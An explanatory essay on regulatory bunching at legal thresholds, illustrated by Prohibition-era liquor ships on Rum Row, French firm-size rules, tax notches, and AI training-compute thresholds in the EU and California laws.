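# Stopping just short of the limit: Rum Row, regulatory bunching and AI compute thresholds

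## How a legal threshold changes where people stop

Many laws begin to apply at a fixed number, and some of the people they target stop just short of it. During Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, ships loaded with liquor anchored a little more than three miles off New York and sold their cargo to small boats from the shore, as Lawson recounts in *Smugglers, Bootleggers, Scofflaws* (2011). The US territorial sea, the water over which the country claimed sovereignty, ended three nautical miles from the coast. Bill McCoy, the most famous of the captains, told a New Jersey judge in 1925, "I was outside the three-mile limit, selling whisky, and good whisky" (BoatUS, *The Real McCoy*).

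Many French labour laws start to apply to a firm when it reaches 50 employees, according to *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012). Goubault, an employer interviewed for Canadian HR Reporter's *Weary French employers square up as Hollande takes on '50th worker' reform*, had several times considered hiring a 50th worker but saw no point in it. Goubault said the hire would cost 3.5 per cent of the firm's total salary bill and bring many new obligations.

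The two cases have the same structure. A rule's threshold, or line, is the value at which it begins to apply. The running variable is the quantity the rule measures, which is distance from shore for the ship and headcount for the firm. Bunching means that more cases sit just on the favourable side of the line than would without the rule. For a ship the favourable side is the seaward one, so "crossing" means coming closer in. One ship at three miles is little evidence of bunching, but by 1922 federal officials had counted hundreds, with up to 60 off the New Jersey coast alone, as Thiesen reports in *Catching the rumrunners* (2021).

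Excess mass is the number of extra cases in the bunch, measured against an estimate of how the cases would have been distributed without the rule. Viscusi and Deen (2012) reported in *Why France Has So Many 49-Employee Companies* that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. The ratio strongly suggests a bunch, but measuring the bunch's size also requires an estimate of how many firms would have had 49 employees without the rule.

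### Notches and kinks

A threshold can be a notch or a kink. At a notch, the total burden jumps when someone goes even slightly over. At a kink, only the burden on each further unit changes. An ordinary income tax bracket is a kink, because a person who earns one dollar past it pays the higher rate only on that dollar.

*Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) gives an American example of a notch. The Saver's Credit refunded part of what people put into retirement accounts. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50 per cent of up to $2,000 in deposits, but at $30,001 the rate fell to 20 per cent, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

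An invented example shows how a notch changes behaviour. Suppose every firm in an industry has a fixed capacity and earns 100 per unit. The government then requires any firm that makes more than 50 units to buy a licence, which costs 1,000. A firm with capacity for 55 units could make all 55, earn 5,500 and keep 4,500 after paying for the licence. It does better by stopping at 50 and keeping 5,000.

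| Firm's capacity | Keeps if it stops at 50 | Keeps at full capacity, licence costs 1,000 | Keeps at full capacity, licence costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 5,000 |
| 55 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,400 |
| 59 | 5,000 | 4,900 | 5,800 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| 65 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 6,400 |

With the licence at 1,000, every firm able to make between 51 and 59 units does better by stopping at 50. A firm with capacity for 60 does equally well either way, and a larger firm does better to pay for the licence and keep producing. The range between 50 and 60 is called the dominated range, meaning the range just past a notch where whoever is subject to the rule would be better off stopping at the threshold.

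Now suppose there are ten firms at each capacity from 40 to 70. Without the licence requirement, ten firms make 50 units. The requirement raises that number to a hundred, because the ninety firms in the dominated range also make 50. The excess mass at 50 is 90 firms, and the distribution has a hole from 51 to 59 units.

If the licence cost 100 instead, nearly all of this would disappear. A firm with capacity for 51 would be indifferent, and every firm with more capacity should cross. In general, the width of the dominated range equals the cost of crossing divided by the value of one more unit. When units are worth 100, the range is ten units wide with a licence at 1,000 and one unit wide with a licence at 100. Raising the value of a unit narrows the range just as cutting the licence fee does. If each unit earned 500, a licence at 1,000 would hold back only firms within two units of the line.

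Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, derive the same rule for income tax. Let *z* be the threshold income, *t* the tax rate below it, Δ*t* the rise in the rate on all income once a person crosses, and Δ*T* any lump sum due as well. The width of the dominated range is then

(Δ*T* + Δ*t* × *z*) / (1 − *t* − Δ*t*).

Someone whose income is just above the threshold takes home less than someone who stops at it. The width of this range of incomes is the extra tax due on crossing, divided by the share of each further rupee the taxpayer keeps. If the rate on all income rises from 5 to 6 per cent at 100,000 rupees, crossing costs 1,000 rupees and the taxpayer keeps 0.94 of each further rupee, so the range is about 1,064 rupees wide. Someone earning 101,064 rupees takes home the same 95,000 as someone earning 100,000.

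The dominated range is the minimum range from which people move back to the line. In the licence example, a firm with capacity for 62 units would keep 200 more by crossing, but an owner who finds the work tiresome might still stop at 50 rather than make twelve more units. In Kleven and Waseem's model, the dominated range should empty out whatever people's tastes are, and people who are more willing to trade income for leisure move back to the line from further above it.

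A kink has no dominated range. If a levy of 20 on each unit above 50 replaces the licence, the firm with capacity for 55 still earns 80 on each of its last five units, so it makes them. Only firms that would have earned less than 20 on each of those units before the levy will stop at 50.

Pakistan's income tax provided something close to a direct test of this difference. It had many brackets, and each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so every bracket began with a notch. Kleven and Waseem examined the records of all personal income tax filers from 2006 to 2008 and found sharp bunching below the notches and fewer people than expected above them. In 2008 a reform let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one with kinks, which in effect removed the notches for anyone who wanted to pay less tax. The bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared. Some bunching occasionally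 appeared at the new kinks, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The same records show that a bunch can be small even when the incentive to move is strong. About 90 per cent of the wage earners in the dominated ranges stayed there, even though they could have had more money for less work. Among the self-employed the figure was 50 to 80 per cent. If 90 per cent of the firms in the licence example also stayed put, only nine of the ninety would move to 50, and the excess mass would be a tenth of what the incentives alone predict. Economists call whatever keeps people from responding "frictions". In Pakistan much of the friction seems to have been ignorance, since people with less experience of filing were more likely to be in the dominated range, and some people made the same mistake repeatedly. A liquor syndicate or a company with a legal department is presumably less likely to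 overlook the line, though other frictions may affect it.

### When a bunch forms

A notch doesn't produce bunching everywhere. Four conditions have to hold, at least roughly.

1. Crossing is costly. What counts is the cost relative to the value of going further, as in the licence example. A fee that is large in absolute terms will hold back very few subjects if another unit is worth nearly as much as the fee.

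2. The subject controls its position precisely. Slemrod mentions a Canadian welfare programme that paid more to recipients over 30 than to those under 30. Nobody can choose to be 30 a little sooner, so that line can't attract a bunch, however much money is at stake. Taxable income is easier to adjust, especially for the self-employed. A firm whose sales swing unpredictably from month to month is somewhere in between, and may overshoot the line or leave itself a wide margin.

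3. The place just short of the line still serves the subject's purpose. Three miles of water was no great obstacle to a fast motorboat. A photograph caption in the U.S. Coast Guard's *RUM WAR! The Coast Guard* describes a smuggling vessel, the Kirk and Sweeney, whose crew kept cases of liquor on deck to save time when the boats from shore arrived. If the customers had been unable to get out that far, a ship at three miles would have been safe and useless.

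4. The authority acts on the measured value alone. An employer can rely on 49 only if officials won't apply the rules to a firm of 49 that they happen to think important. Some laws leave no such safe spot. American tax law, as Slemrod notes, uses a series of tests on several features at once to decide whether a company's financing counts as debt or equity, so there is no single number to stop at. Other laws keep a fixed line but add a power of designation, which lets a regulator bring a named subject under the rule whatever side of the line it is on.

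The conditions are matters of degree, and they can conflict. A heavier burden past the line gives subjects more reason to stay short of it and so widens the dominated range, but a subject at the far end of a wide range has to give up a lot to get back to the line. At some point, stopping just short of the line no longer serves the subject's purpose, and the subject either crosses and accepts the burden or gives up the activity.

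### Three ways to end up just short of the line

Suppose the conditions hold and a bunch appears in the official figures. It could still mean three quite different things.

The subjects may really have stopped short, as Goubault's firm did when it went without a 50th worker. Here the rule has changed what happens, for better or worse, such as by preventing a job from being created or keeping a ship from coming in.

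They may instead have gone over the threshold and reported a figure below it. A policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that a significant proportion of French firms under-report their headcount in this way, so reported headcounts bunch at 49 even though actual workforces don't.

Misreporting is hard to detect from the bunch alone, because a false 49 looks the same as a true one. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, found a way to detect it in Spain, where a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Tax rates are the same on both sides of the threshold, but the special unit has more auditors per taxpayer. Firms bunched below €6 million, and on average they lowered their reported revenue by about €94,000.

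To find out whether these firms were really selling less, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what the firms spent. Firms that hold back real production to stay under the line should be unusually productive, needing less material and labour for each euro of revenue. Both kinds of spending, as a share of revenue, should therefore be lower just below the line than just above it. Wages fit that prediction, but spending on materials dropped sharply as a share of revenue once firms crossed the line. A real cutback can't produce that pattern by itself, but firms can produce it by hiding sales, exaggerating their purchases and understating their wage bills. This second measurement therefore showed that misreporting was present, though not exactly how much of the bunch it accounts for.

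People can also carry on the activity a rule was meant to cover at full scale, without lying, by a route the rule doesn't measure. In Jerusalem in 2010, the annual property tax in one zone was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, with the higher rate applying to the whole flat. Crossing 120 square metres therefore added about 1,682 shekels a year. Slemrod reports, as an anecdote, that some people bought two adjacent flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them. The tax records would show two small flats where there was one big home. Similarly, some French owners start a second company when the first one nears 50 employees.

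Sellers can also redesign a product to fit a category with lower taxes. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers brought out a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back.

Slemrod has long argued that people respond to taxes most readily by changing the timing of transactions, next by changing how they arrange and report them, and least by changing their actual activity. He says much of the evidence fits this ordering, though nobody has explained it satisfactorily. If he is right, bunching will often make a rule seem to have held back more activity than it has.

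### Training compute as a running variable

Several AI laws use training compute as the running variable, which is less familiar than miles or employees. Training an AI model means passing a great deal of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's law. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the rated speed.

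Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before they start it, so they have a good deal of control over where they end up relative to a threshold. Heim and Koessler nevertheless think compute thresholds are hard to get around. A model trained with less compute will generally be less capable, so they doubt that stopping just short of the threshold would still serve the developer's purpose. But they also report estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. They would exclude the compute spent on those improvements from the count, while a recital to the EU's AI Act includes it. If it is excluded, a developer can keep the main training run under the threshold and make the model more capable afterwards without adding to the count.

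## Rum Row at the three-mile limit, 1921 to 1924

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the manufacture, transport, sale and import of liquor for drinking, and Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce it. An opinion by Attorney General Harry Daugherty, reproduced in GG Archives' *Mr. Daugherty's Liquor Ruling* (1922), applied the ban to foreign ships only in American waters, within three miles of the coast. A British schooner with a hold full of whisky could therefore sit four miles off New Jersey without breaking American law, as long as somebody else took the whisky ashore.

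### Where the three miles came from

The three-mile limit goes back to a dispute over fishing. In 1609 James I forbade foreigners to fish in waters he claimed as British, and the next year a Dutch delegation in London replied that no prince could claim more of the sea than he could command with a cannon. *The Cannon. A Tool for Delimiting Maritime Space* (Pogies, 2021) traces the idea from there to the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who turned it into legal theory in 1703. Bynkershoek found an older test, how far a person could see from land, too vague because it didn't specify whose eyesight counted, from what height, or whether a telescope was allowed, whereas a state could demonstrate the range of a gun.

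Strictly applied, the cannon rule protected only coasts that had cannons. Denmark, Norway and Sweden instead claimed a continuous belt of sea, whether or not the shore had guns, and during the eighteenth century jurists merged the two practices into a general limit of three miles. The guns of the time probably couldn't fire that far. *Three-Mile Limit*, a 1939 newspaper article on Papers Past, puts the maximum range at not much more than two miles even in 1814. Wyndham Walker wondered whether jurists had invented the link with cannon range to reconcile conflicting practices, a suggestion that *The Historical Origins of the Three-Mile Limit* (Kent, 1954) describes as a challenge to the generally accepted view.

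The United States adopted the three-mile limit in 1793, when captures near its coast raised the question of how far its protection reached. In NOAA's *To Certain Foreign Ministers in the United States*, Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, told foreign diplomats that officers would use a limit of one sea league, or three geographical miles, until the countries concerned could discuss the matter. Jefferson thought the American coast justified a much wider belt, but he expected no objection to three miles because no country claimed less. Captors had taken the British brig Fanny four or five miles from land, so under this rule she had been outside American protection.

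The three-mile limit began as a stopgap, but the United States and Britain wrote it into a treaty in 1818, and by 1900 about twenty states had adopted it, according to *End of the Old Order* (2025). Britain was its chief defender, because narrow coastal waters left more of the sea open to British warships, merchant ships and fishing boats. Britain's support made the limit hard to change in the 1920s, since many of the liquor ships flew the British flag.

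### From the warehouse to the beach

American officers could stop an American ship on the high seas, so American owners wanted foreign registry. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the British Ambassador (Geddes)*, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes complained to Britain in 1922 that smugglers in the Bahamas signed their vessels over to British subjects on paper, obtained British registry, and went on owning the vessels.

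The ship then took on liquor somewhere that allowed it. Nassau, the Bahamian capital, was the main southern depot, and Geist's *Rum Row* cites one historian's estimate that as much as ten million quarts passed through it in a year. In the north, ships loaded at Saint-Pierre, a French island off Newfoundland with no prohibition law. A Canadian newspaper story, gregandjim.ca's *April 21, 1923* (2022), follows a 150-ton schooner from Halifax to Saint-Pierre, carrying a young man from Montreal and $42,000 in cash in a locker. The warehouses on the wharves there held hundreds of thousands of cases that steamers had brought from Scotland and France.

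*Listening to the Rumrunners* (Mowry, 2014) explains that the captain's papers gave a destination where importing liquor was legal. Some captains carried two sets of papers. Hughes had information that Bahamian customs officers would clear a ship with liquor for Halifax, Tampico or Saint-Pierre, and would also clear it "in ballast", meaning without cargo, for an American port. The captain could show the first set if American officers found the liquor, then use the second to enter an American harbour once the liquor was gone.

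The ship then anchored outside the limit and waited for customers. Selling there was also legal. The New Zealand Herald's *The Twelve Mile Limit* (1923) noted that moving liquor between vessels outside territorial waters broke neither British nor international law. Buyers came out in contact boats, usually small craft piloted by local fishermen, and carried the liquor ashore, which was illegal. Monmouth Timeline describes flat-bottomed skiffs that ran up on Jersey shore beaches at night, unloaded into a waiting truck and sped away. Some contact boats had 400-horsepower aircraft engines, which the government was selling for $100 each, according to Defense Media Network. Smugglers in the Bahamas sewed bottles, six at a time, into triangular burlap packs that were easy to unload and took up little room in the hold.

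William McCoy usually gets the credit for this arrangement. According to *Meeting on Rum-Row 1922* (Hubbard, 2015), McCoy and his brother Ben sold a fleet of motor and tour boats in Florida, and in August 1920 McCoy bought a fishing schooner, the Henry L. Marshall, in Gloucester, Massachusetts. The first run made $15,000, BoatUS reports, and the second took the Marshall to New York. McCoy became known for good liquor at high prices. Lawson notes that a biography published at the end of Prohibition exploited that reputation, so it's hard to tell how much of the arrangement McCoy invented and how much of it other captains worked out for themselves.

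There were several Rum Rows. Thiesen lists fleets off Boston, New York, Chesapeake Bay, New Orleans and the West Coast. Time's *National Affairs* reported that the ships off Highlands, New Jersey, supplied Scranton, Philadelphia and Trenton, while another fleet around Sandy Hook supplied New York. It also reported that shipbuilders in Highlands, once a quiet fishing village, were so busy that skippers and crews had to do their own repairs.

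### How many ships there were

Thiesen, a Coast Guard historian, credited the count of up to 60 ships off New Jersey to the Federal Prohibition Commission, not to Coast Guard patrols, and doesn't explain how the commission counted. Monmouth Timeline also reports that people sometimes saw as many as 60 at once, but gives no date. Reporters in the 1920s found fewer. Time put the fleet off the Jersey coast at about 15 vessels, and Chamberlin (1923), in *Sea Battle Impends as Rum Ships Arm*, reported 14 or 16 off Block Island, Rhode Island. Defense Media Network gives more than 150 for the whole fleet in 1924.

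These numbers don't necessarily conflict. Sixty may have been a peak and 15 an ordinary day, and "hundreds" may include ships that came, sold out and left over several months. But officials with too few boats had reason to exaggerate the size of the fleet, as did reporters who wanted an exciting story. It seems safe to say that dozens of ships sometimes lay off New York and New Jersey at once, but any more exact figure is a guess.

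Estimates of the amount of liquor are no more reliable. According to the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's summary of the Attorney General's report for 1923, 1.3 million gallons reached the United States from the Bahamas in twelve months. That is 5.2 million quarts, about half of the ten million in Geist's account.

The excess mass is easier to judge than the raw count, because hardly any ship had an innocent reason to be there. Hughes told the British in the same U.S. State Department letter that ships trading legitimately between Nassau and Halifax would apparently stay at least twelve miles from the American shore for the whole voyage. Fishing boats and ships bound for New York did come closer, but they didn't anchor off the coast to sell liquor. So nearly all the liquor ships, however many there were, belong to the excess.

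### Why they stopped where they did

The trade met all four conditions for a bunch, though two of them only roughly.

A captain who crossed the line risked seizure of his ship and cargo and gained very little. A motorboat doing 20 knots covers three nautical miles in nine minutes, so coming in to one mile would have saved each customer only six minutes in each direction. The Coast Guard had only 89 vessels for the whole American coast and seized less than an estimated 5 per cent of the liquor, according to Sea History (2019), but a schooner at anchor would have been much easier to catch than a skiff. In the terms of the licence example, another mile was worth so little that the dominated range covered most of the water between the line and the shore. A ship that stopped at two miles, for example, would have risked seizure and still needed the contact boats. Going all the way into port removed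 the need for those boats, and some captains tried it. Lawson mentions one, George Jeffries, who made 40 successful trips into New York harbour before officers caught him.

A captain within sight of land could fix a ship's position fairly well but could not always control it. In November 1923 a judge at Jacksonville released a British schooner, the Louise F., because her crew had brought her inside three miles against her officers' wishes, as Dominion's *Liquor Ships* (1923) reported. Many captains left a margin. Time placed the Jersey fleet seven or eight miles out, and the ships Chamberlin described lay ten miles beyond the limit. Caution about navigation can hardly explain a margin that wide. Captains had also begun to doubt that the Americans would respect the three-mile line, and Sea History reports that ships moved out past twelve miles after courts upheld a seizure beyond three miles.

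Even at eight miles, the ships were close enough for customers to reach. But they were outside American jurisdiction, so no American police came to help them. According to Time, crews on the Jersey row carried .45 automatics because they didn't trust the bootleggers who came to buy. Lawson describes 24 armed New Yorkers plundering a ship while its agent was spending the evening on Broadway. The profits evidently made up for the danger. One schooner in the Jersey fleet, the Tuscarora, unloaded 2,000 cases a week.

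The remaining condition was that officials act on a ship's position alone, and it held for most foreign ships because Britain insisted on it. In September 1922 the US cabinet decided to caution prohibition officers against searching foreign ships beyond three miles, according to the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *American Items*. The following year, *The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State* warned that any attempt to seize a British ship beyond that limit would create "a very serious situation".

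McCoy lost that protection twice. In the summer of 1921 American officers seized the Henry L. Marshall off New Jersey, outside the limit but less than five miles out. Chilton explained that Britain didn't protest because of how the schooner had obtained its British registry, and that Britain still considered it American. Lehmann recounts in *The Long Blue Line* that the Coast Guard cutter Seneca caught McCoy six miles off Sea Bright in November 1923, after a long standoff that ended when a shell from the cutter landed a few feet from his fleeing ship. Monmouth Timeline reports that this time the State Department had persuaded Britain not to interfere. McCoy told the judge he had been outside the three-mile limit, and he was right, but the arrest still ended his career. It worked much like a designation, in that two governments agreed to treat one well-known smuggler as though he were inside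 the limit.

### Senator Sterling's letter

American officials knew that the position of the line was a large part of their problem. In a 1922 letter to Hughes, *Senator Thomas Sterling to the Secretary of State*, Sterling wrote of the "very great difficulty" of enforcing Prohibition if foreign vessels could come to the three-mile limit and "station themselves there" to sell drink for Americans to carry ashore. Sterling, who had sponsored prohibition legislation in the Senate, had introduced an amendment to the tariff bill that would extend the limit to eighteen miles. He called the figure tentative but wanted at least twelve.

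Sterling argued that the three-mile limit should go because the reason for it had gone. It was based on the range of a cannon, and modern guns carried five to seven times as far. By the same reasoning, the limit would now be fifteen to twenty-one miles, a range that includes the eighteen miles in his amendment. He also cited American customs laws that already reached twelve miles, and Norway, which he understood had gone to twelve to stop liquor smuggling. He would have preferred Britain to agree, but he thought the United States could act without it.

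He explained why the United States had a right to a wider limit, but not what would stop smugglers from anchoring at its new edge. A wider limit would help only if the contact boats couldn't manage the longer trip, and the range of a gun doesn't affect how far a skiff can go. The Tariff Act of 1922 and a 1924 treaty with Britain later tested the idea.

The ships on Rum Row stopped outside the line to defeat the law, so Sterling didn't need to ask whether stopping there did any harm. Prohibition was meant to keep liquor out of the country, and the ships' liquor was on its way in. A firm that stays at 49 employees, by contrast, may be doing what the law intends. If a legislature exempts small firms from a costly duty because they are small, a firm that stays small and exempt hasn't cheated anybody. It resembles a ship on Rum Row only if it has some equivalent of the contact boats that carried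 the liquor ashore, such as the second company that some French owners start.

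## How the limit moved to twelve miles, one hour and beyond

The American territorial sea stayed at three miles throughout Prohibition, although popular histories of Rum Row often say that Congress moved the limit from three miles to twelve on April 21, 1924. Prologue Magazine says more loosely that the patrolled area moved to twelve miles that year. The act Congress passed on April 21 authorised a temporary increase in the size of the Coast Guard, according to Voteview's *68th Congress > House > Vote 39*.

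In 1922 Congress extended the distance at which American officers could board and seize foreign ships to twelve miles. Britain refused to accept that, and in 1924 the two governments settled on the distance a boat could travel in an hour. People came to confuse the two limits, probably because an hour's travel averaged about twelve nautical miles by Defense Media Network's estimate. But a ship anchored sixteen miles out, which was safe under a twelve-mile rule, might not be safe under a one-hour rule.

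### The customs zone of 1922

A customs zone is a belt of water in which a state claims only the power to board and search ships to enforce its customs laws. The United States had claimed one since 1790, extending four leagues, or twelve miles, from the coast, but it covered only ships bound for the United States. A liquor ship with papers for Halifax or Nassau was officially bound elsewhere. Section 581 of the Tariff Act of 1922 removed that restriction. Coast Guard officers could stop and search any vessel within twelve miles, and seize it if they found a violation that made the ship or its cargo liable to forfeiture.

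The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed this history in *Cook v. United States* (1933) and found that the government had made only limited use of the new power against Britain. Both before and after the Act, if Britain protested a seizure beyond three miles, the Americans released the ship unless it was bound for the United States or had used its own boats and crew to land the liquor. Britain objected even to these exceptions, though they did not cover most ships on Rum Row, which left the landing to their customers.

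Hughes, the Secretary of State, had tried to get British consent first. In June 1922 he proposed a treaty that would let each country search the other's ships out to twelve miles. Britain refused, saying it couldn't abandon so important a principle "to meet a temporary emergency", according to the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association. *End of the Old Order* explains that the British feared accepting one twelve-mile zone would set a precedent for more on other coasts.

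The United States had made the same argument in 1863, when it told Spain that it couldn't widen Cuba's waters to six miles by decree, because Spain could then just as well decree ten, twenty or fifty. *Memorandum by Mr. William R. Vallance* (Vallance, 1925), written for the State Department, records a meeting at which the British ambassador quoted this argument back to American officials.

### Cunard v. Mellon and the bargain

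Britain changed its position because of the bars on its ocean liners. On April 30, 1923, in *Cunard Steamship Co. v. Mellon*, the Supreme Court ruled that Prohibition applied to all merchant ships in American waters, including foreign ones. A British liner couldn't enter New York with wine for the return voyage, even in a locked store, so the British lines needed a concession that only Washington could give.

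In June, Hughes sent a draft treaty that would let British ships bring liquor into American ports under seal and let each country search the other's ships for contraband within twelve miles of its coast. Britain still thought this looked like an extension of territorial waters. At the end of October, President Coolidge told reporters he was awaiting official confirmation that Britain had accepted a twelve-mile search, according to the Evening Post's *Room for Chasing* (1923). Newspaper readers had therefore heard of a "twelve-mile limit" before any treaty existed. The Imperial Conference, a meeting of the British and dominion governments, agreed to negotiate an exception for liquor smuggling. It also declared the three-mile doctrine fundamental to British policy, The Spectator (1923) reported.

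Britain then sent its own draft, which gave the Americans roughly what they wanted without specifying twelve miles. Hughes accepted it with small wording changes and signed the treaty on January 23, 1924. The Senate approved it 61 to 7 after three hours behind closed doors, according to Time's *Prohibition the British*. The treaty took effect on May 22.

The UK Foreign Office's *Convention between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1924) declares in Article 1 both countries' firm intention to uphold three miles as the proper limit of territorial waters. Under Article 2, Britain "will raise no objection" if American officers board a British ship beyond that limit to find out whether it is smuggling liquor. They may search the ship if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and seize it if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the liquor import laws or is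 trying to. They may do this only within the distance from the coast that the suspected vessel can travel in one hour. Article 3 allows the liners to carry sealed liquor into American waters.

People misread the treaty almost at once. In July 1924 a British MP, Sir Walter de Frece, asked how many British ships the Americans had searched under the treaty "extending the zone of right of search to 12 miles". The Prime Minister replied that, as far as the government knew, the Americans had seized no British ship under the treaty, and that "this Treaty does not extend the zone of right of search to 12 miles" (Hansard, 1924).

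### One hour from shore

The one-hour rule is a relative threshold, which is one defined by something that can change, in this case a vessel's speed. If a schooner that makes 8 knots is to land its own liquor, officers can seize it up to 8 nautical miles offshore. They can seize a vessel that makes 30 knots up to 30 nautical miles offshore.

If another vessel was to carry the liquor ashore, the treaty used that vessel's speed to set the distance. A slow schooner that sold to fast motorboats therefore had to anchor much farther out than her own speed would require.

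| Contact boat's speed | One-hour line | Trip to shore from 3 miles | Trip from 12 miles | Trip from the one-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 knots | 8 miles | 23 minutes | 90 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 12 knots | 12 miles | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20 knots | 20 miles | 9 minutes | 36 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 30 knots | 30 miles | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 60 minutes |

Senator Sterling had wanted to tie the limit to the range of modern guns. The one-hour rule instead tied it to the distance the contact boat could travel in an hour. A smuggler could shorten the trip from a fixed limit by buying a bigger engine, but the one-hour limit moved out in proportion to the boat's speed, so the trip still took an hour. The limit could therefore keep up with better engines without a new treaty.

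One weakness of the rule was that a ship selling only to 8-knot boats could lie nine miles out, well inside the American customs zone, and still be beyond the treaty's reach. A more serious weakness was that distance from shore alone did not determine which side of the one-hour line a ship was on. A captain or a Coast Guard officer with good bearings could work out the distance, but they also had to know the speed of a boat that might not have arrived yet.

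Smugglers understood this quickly. *The Marjorie E. Bachman*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts in 1925, concerned a Canadian schooner that lay 21.2 miles from the nearest land in October 1924. Disguised government agents came alongside in a motorboat to buy liquor, and somebody on the schooner asked how fast their boat could go. It was a sea sled that could do 35 to 40 miles an hour, but the agents said 15, and those aboard the schooner then sold them 25 cases.

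At 15 miles an hour, the line would have been 15 miles out and the schooner safely beyond it, but the sled's real speed put her well inside. The judge found no evidence that the schooner's crew had ever dealt, or meant to deal, with a boat fast enough to reach land within an hour. A captain could now stay on the favourable side of the line by anchoring farther out or by turning away customers with fast boats.

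### Whose speed counts

Officers also made mistakes about speed. In *The Frances Louise*, a 1924 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, officers had seized a schooner that July because they believed the Katherine B, the boat that had collected its liquor, could reach land in an hour, but they later found that it couldn't.

In *United States v. Henning* (1925), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama, nobody could say which boat was going to come out to the liquor ship. The Frances E, a British ship, had left Havana with liquor and papers for Honduras. The Coast Guard found her anchored about 16 miles off the west coast of Florida, some 700 miles in the opposite direction, with less liquor aboard than her papers listed. She couldn't have covered 16 miles in an hour. The boats that usually served liquor ships in those waters could easily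 have done so, but the prosecution had no evidence that any particular boat had been out to her.

The defence argued that without a particular boat only the Frances E's own speed counted, so the crew should go free. Judge Ervin disagreed and told the jury that, if the crew meant to sell to whoever came out, it could consider the speed of the boats ordinarily used for that purpose in the area. The jury convicted, and Ervin refused a new trial. But he rejected the government's second argument, that the hour should be measured from a beacon on a submerged reef four miles closer to the ship, because the treaty used the word "coast" and, he reasoned, a beacon standing in the water has no coast.

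Ervin's reading made the rule much easier to enforce, because a prosecutor could prove the average speed of local boats instead of tracking down one boat. A captain could also predict the line more easily, since he could find out what boats were common on that stretch of coast. But a captain who sold to anyone could no longer protect himself by asking each customer's speed.

Britain preferred the stricter reading. At the December 1925 meeting, the ambassador raised the case of the Hazel E. Herman, which the Coast Guard had seized 16 miles offshore near New Orleans. Her master admitted that about 1,000 cases of liquor had gone ashore. Six captured smuggling boats averaged about 22 miles an hour, and Vallance argued that it was reasonable to infer that similar boats had carried the liquor. According to Vallance, the British view was that the Americans had to prove the speed of a specific boat.

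*The Over the Top* (1925), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, had by then caused the government a bigger problem. Agents in a sea sled had bought 25 cases of whisky for $550 from a British schooner 19 miles off Block Island. The sled could do about 30 knots, but only when empty, in daylight and in sheltered water. Judge Thomas held that the relevant speed was the sled's speed at night with three men and 25 cases aboard, in the conditions of the actual sale. The agents could have timed the sled under those conditions, but they had instead gone to a nearby cutter and unloaded most of the whisky there.

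Thomas would have dismissed the case for that reason alone, but he had a second one. The treaty let officers seize a ship that had broken American law, and he could find none that the schooner had broken. The statute against unloading foreign goods without a permit applied only within twelve miles of shore. Congress could extend it, he wrote, but hadn't, and a treaty couldn't create a crime by itself. On this view, officers might be entitled to board a ship between the twelve-mile line and the one-hour line, but selling liquor there was legal. The New Zealand Times' *Twelve-Mile Limit* (1925) reported the decision as a ruling that sales beyond twelve miles were legal, so the popular account had some basis in at least one court's ruling.

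A federal judge in New York had already ruled the opposite, that the treaty extended American criminal law to British ships as far out as the moving line. Mabel Walker Willebrandt, an assistant attorney general, told the ambassador that the outcome depended partly on whether the court sat in a "wet" or a "dry" part of the country. She expected the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

*Ford v. United States* (1927) concerned the Quadra, a British ship that had loaded 12,000 cases at Vancouver and, according to the indictment, sailed to within twelve miles of the Farallon Islands, off San Francisco. The Supreme Court held that the power to bring in a ship included the power to prosecute the people on board, though the treaty doesn't mention them. It also held that people at sea could be guilty of conspiring with partners on land to break American law. Prosecutors could therefore get round much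 of Thomas's objection if they could show a plan that included somebody ashore. The Court described the treaty as "a definite fixing of the zone of legitimate seizure", although the limit varied with how heavily a motorboat was loaded.

In *Cook v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided which rule applied when the twelve-mile and one-hour limits conflicted. In November 1930 the Coast Guard had boarded the Mazel Tov, a British vessel with a top speed of 10 miles an hour, 11½ miles from the Massachusetts coast. She was inside the twelve-mile customs zone but more than an hour from land. Her owners meant other boats to take the liquor in, but the evidence didn't show that she had contacted anyone ashore or sold anything, so the case was argued on the basis of her own speed. The Court held that the treaty had replaced the twelve-mile rule for British liquor ships and that the seizure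 was unlawful. The twelve-mile zone still applied to ships of countries without such a treaty, and to customs cases that had nothing to do with liquor.

### The sinking of the I'm Alone

On March 20, 1929, the cutter Wolcott ordered the Canadian schooner I'm Alone to stop off Louisiana. Her captain, John Randell, refused, saying he was outside treaty waters. The Wolcott chased her south into the Gulf of Mexico. Two days later a second cutter, the Dexter, sank her more than 200 miles from shore, and a crewman, Leon Mainguy, drowned.

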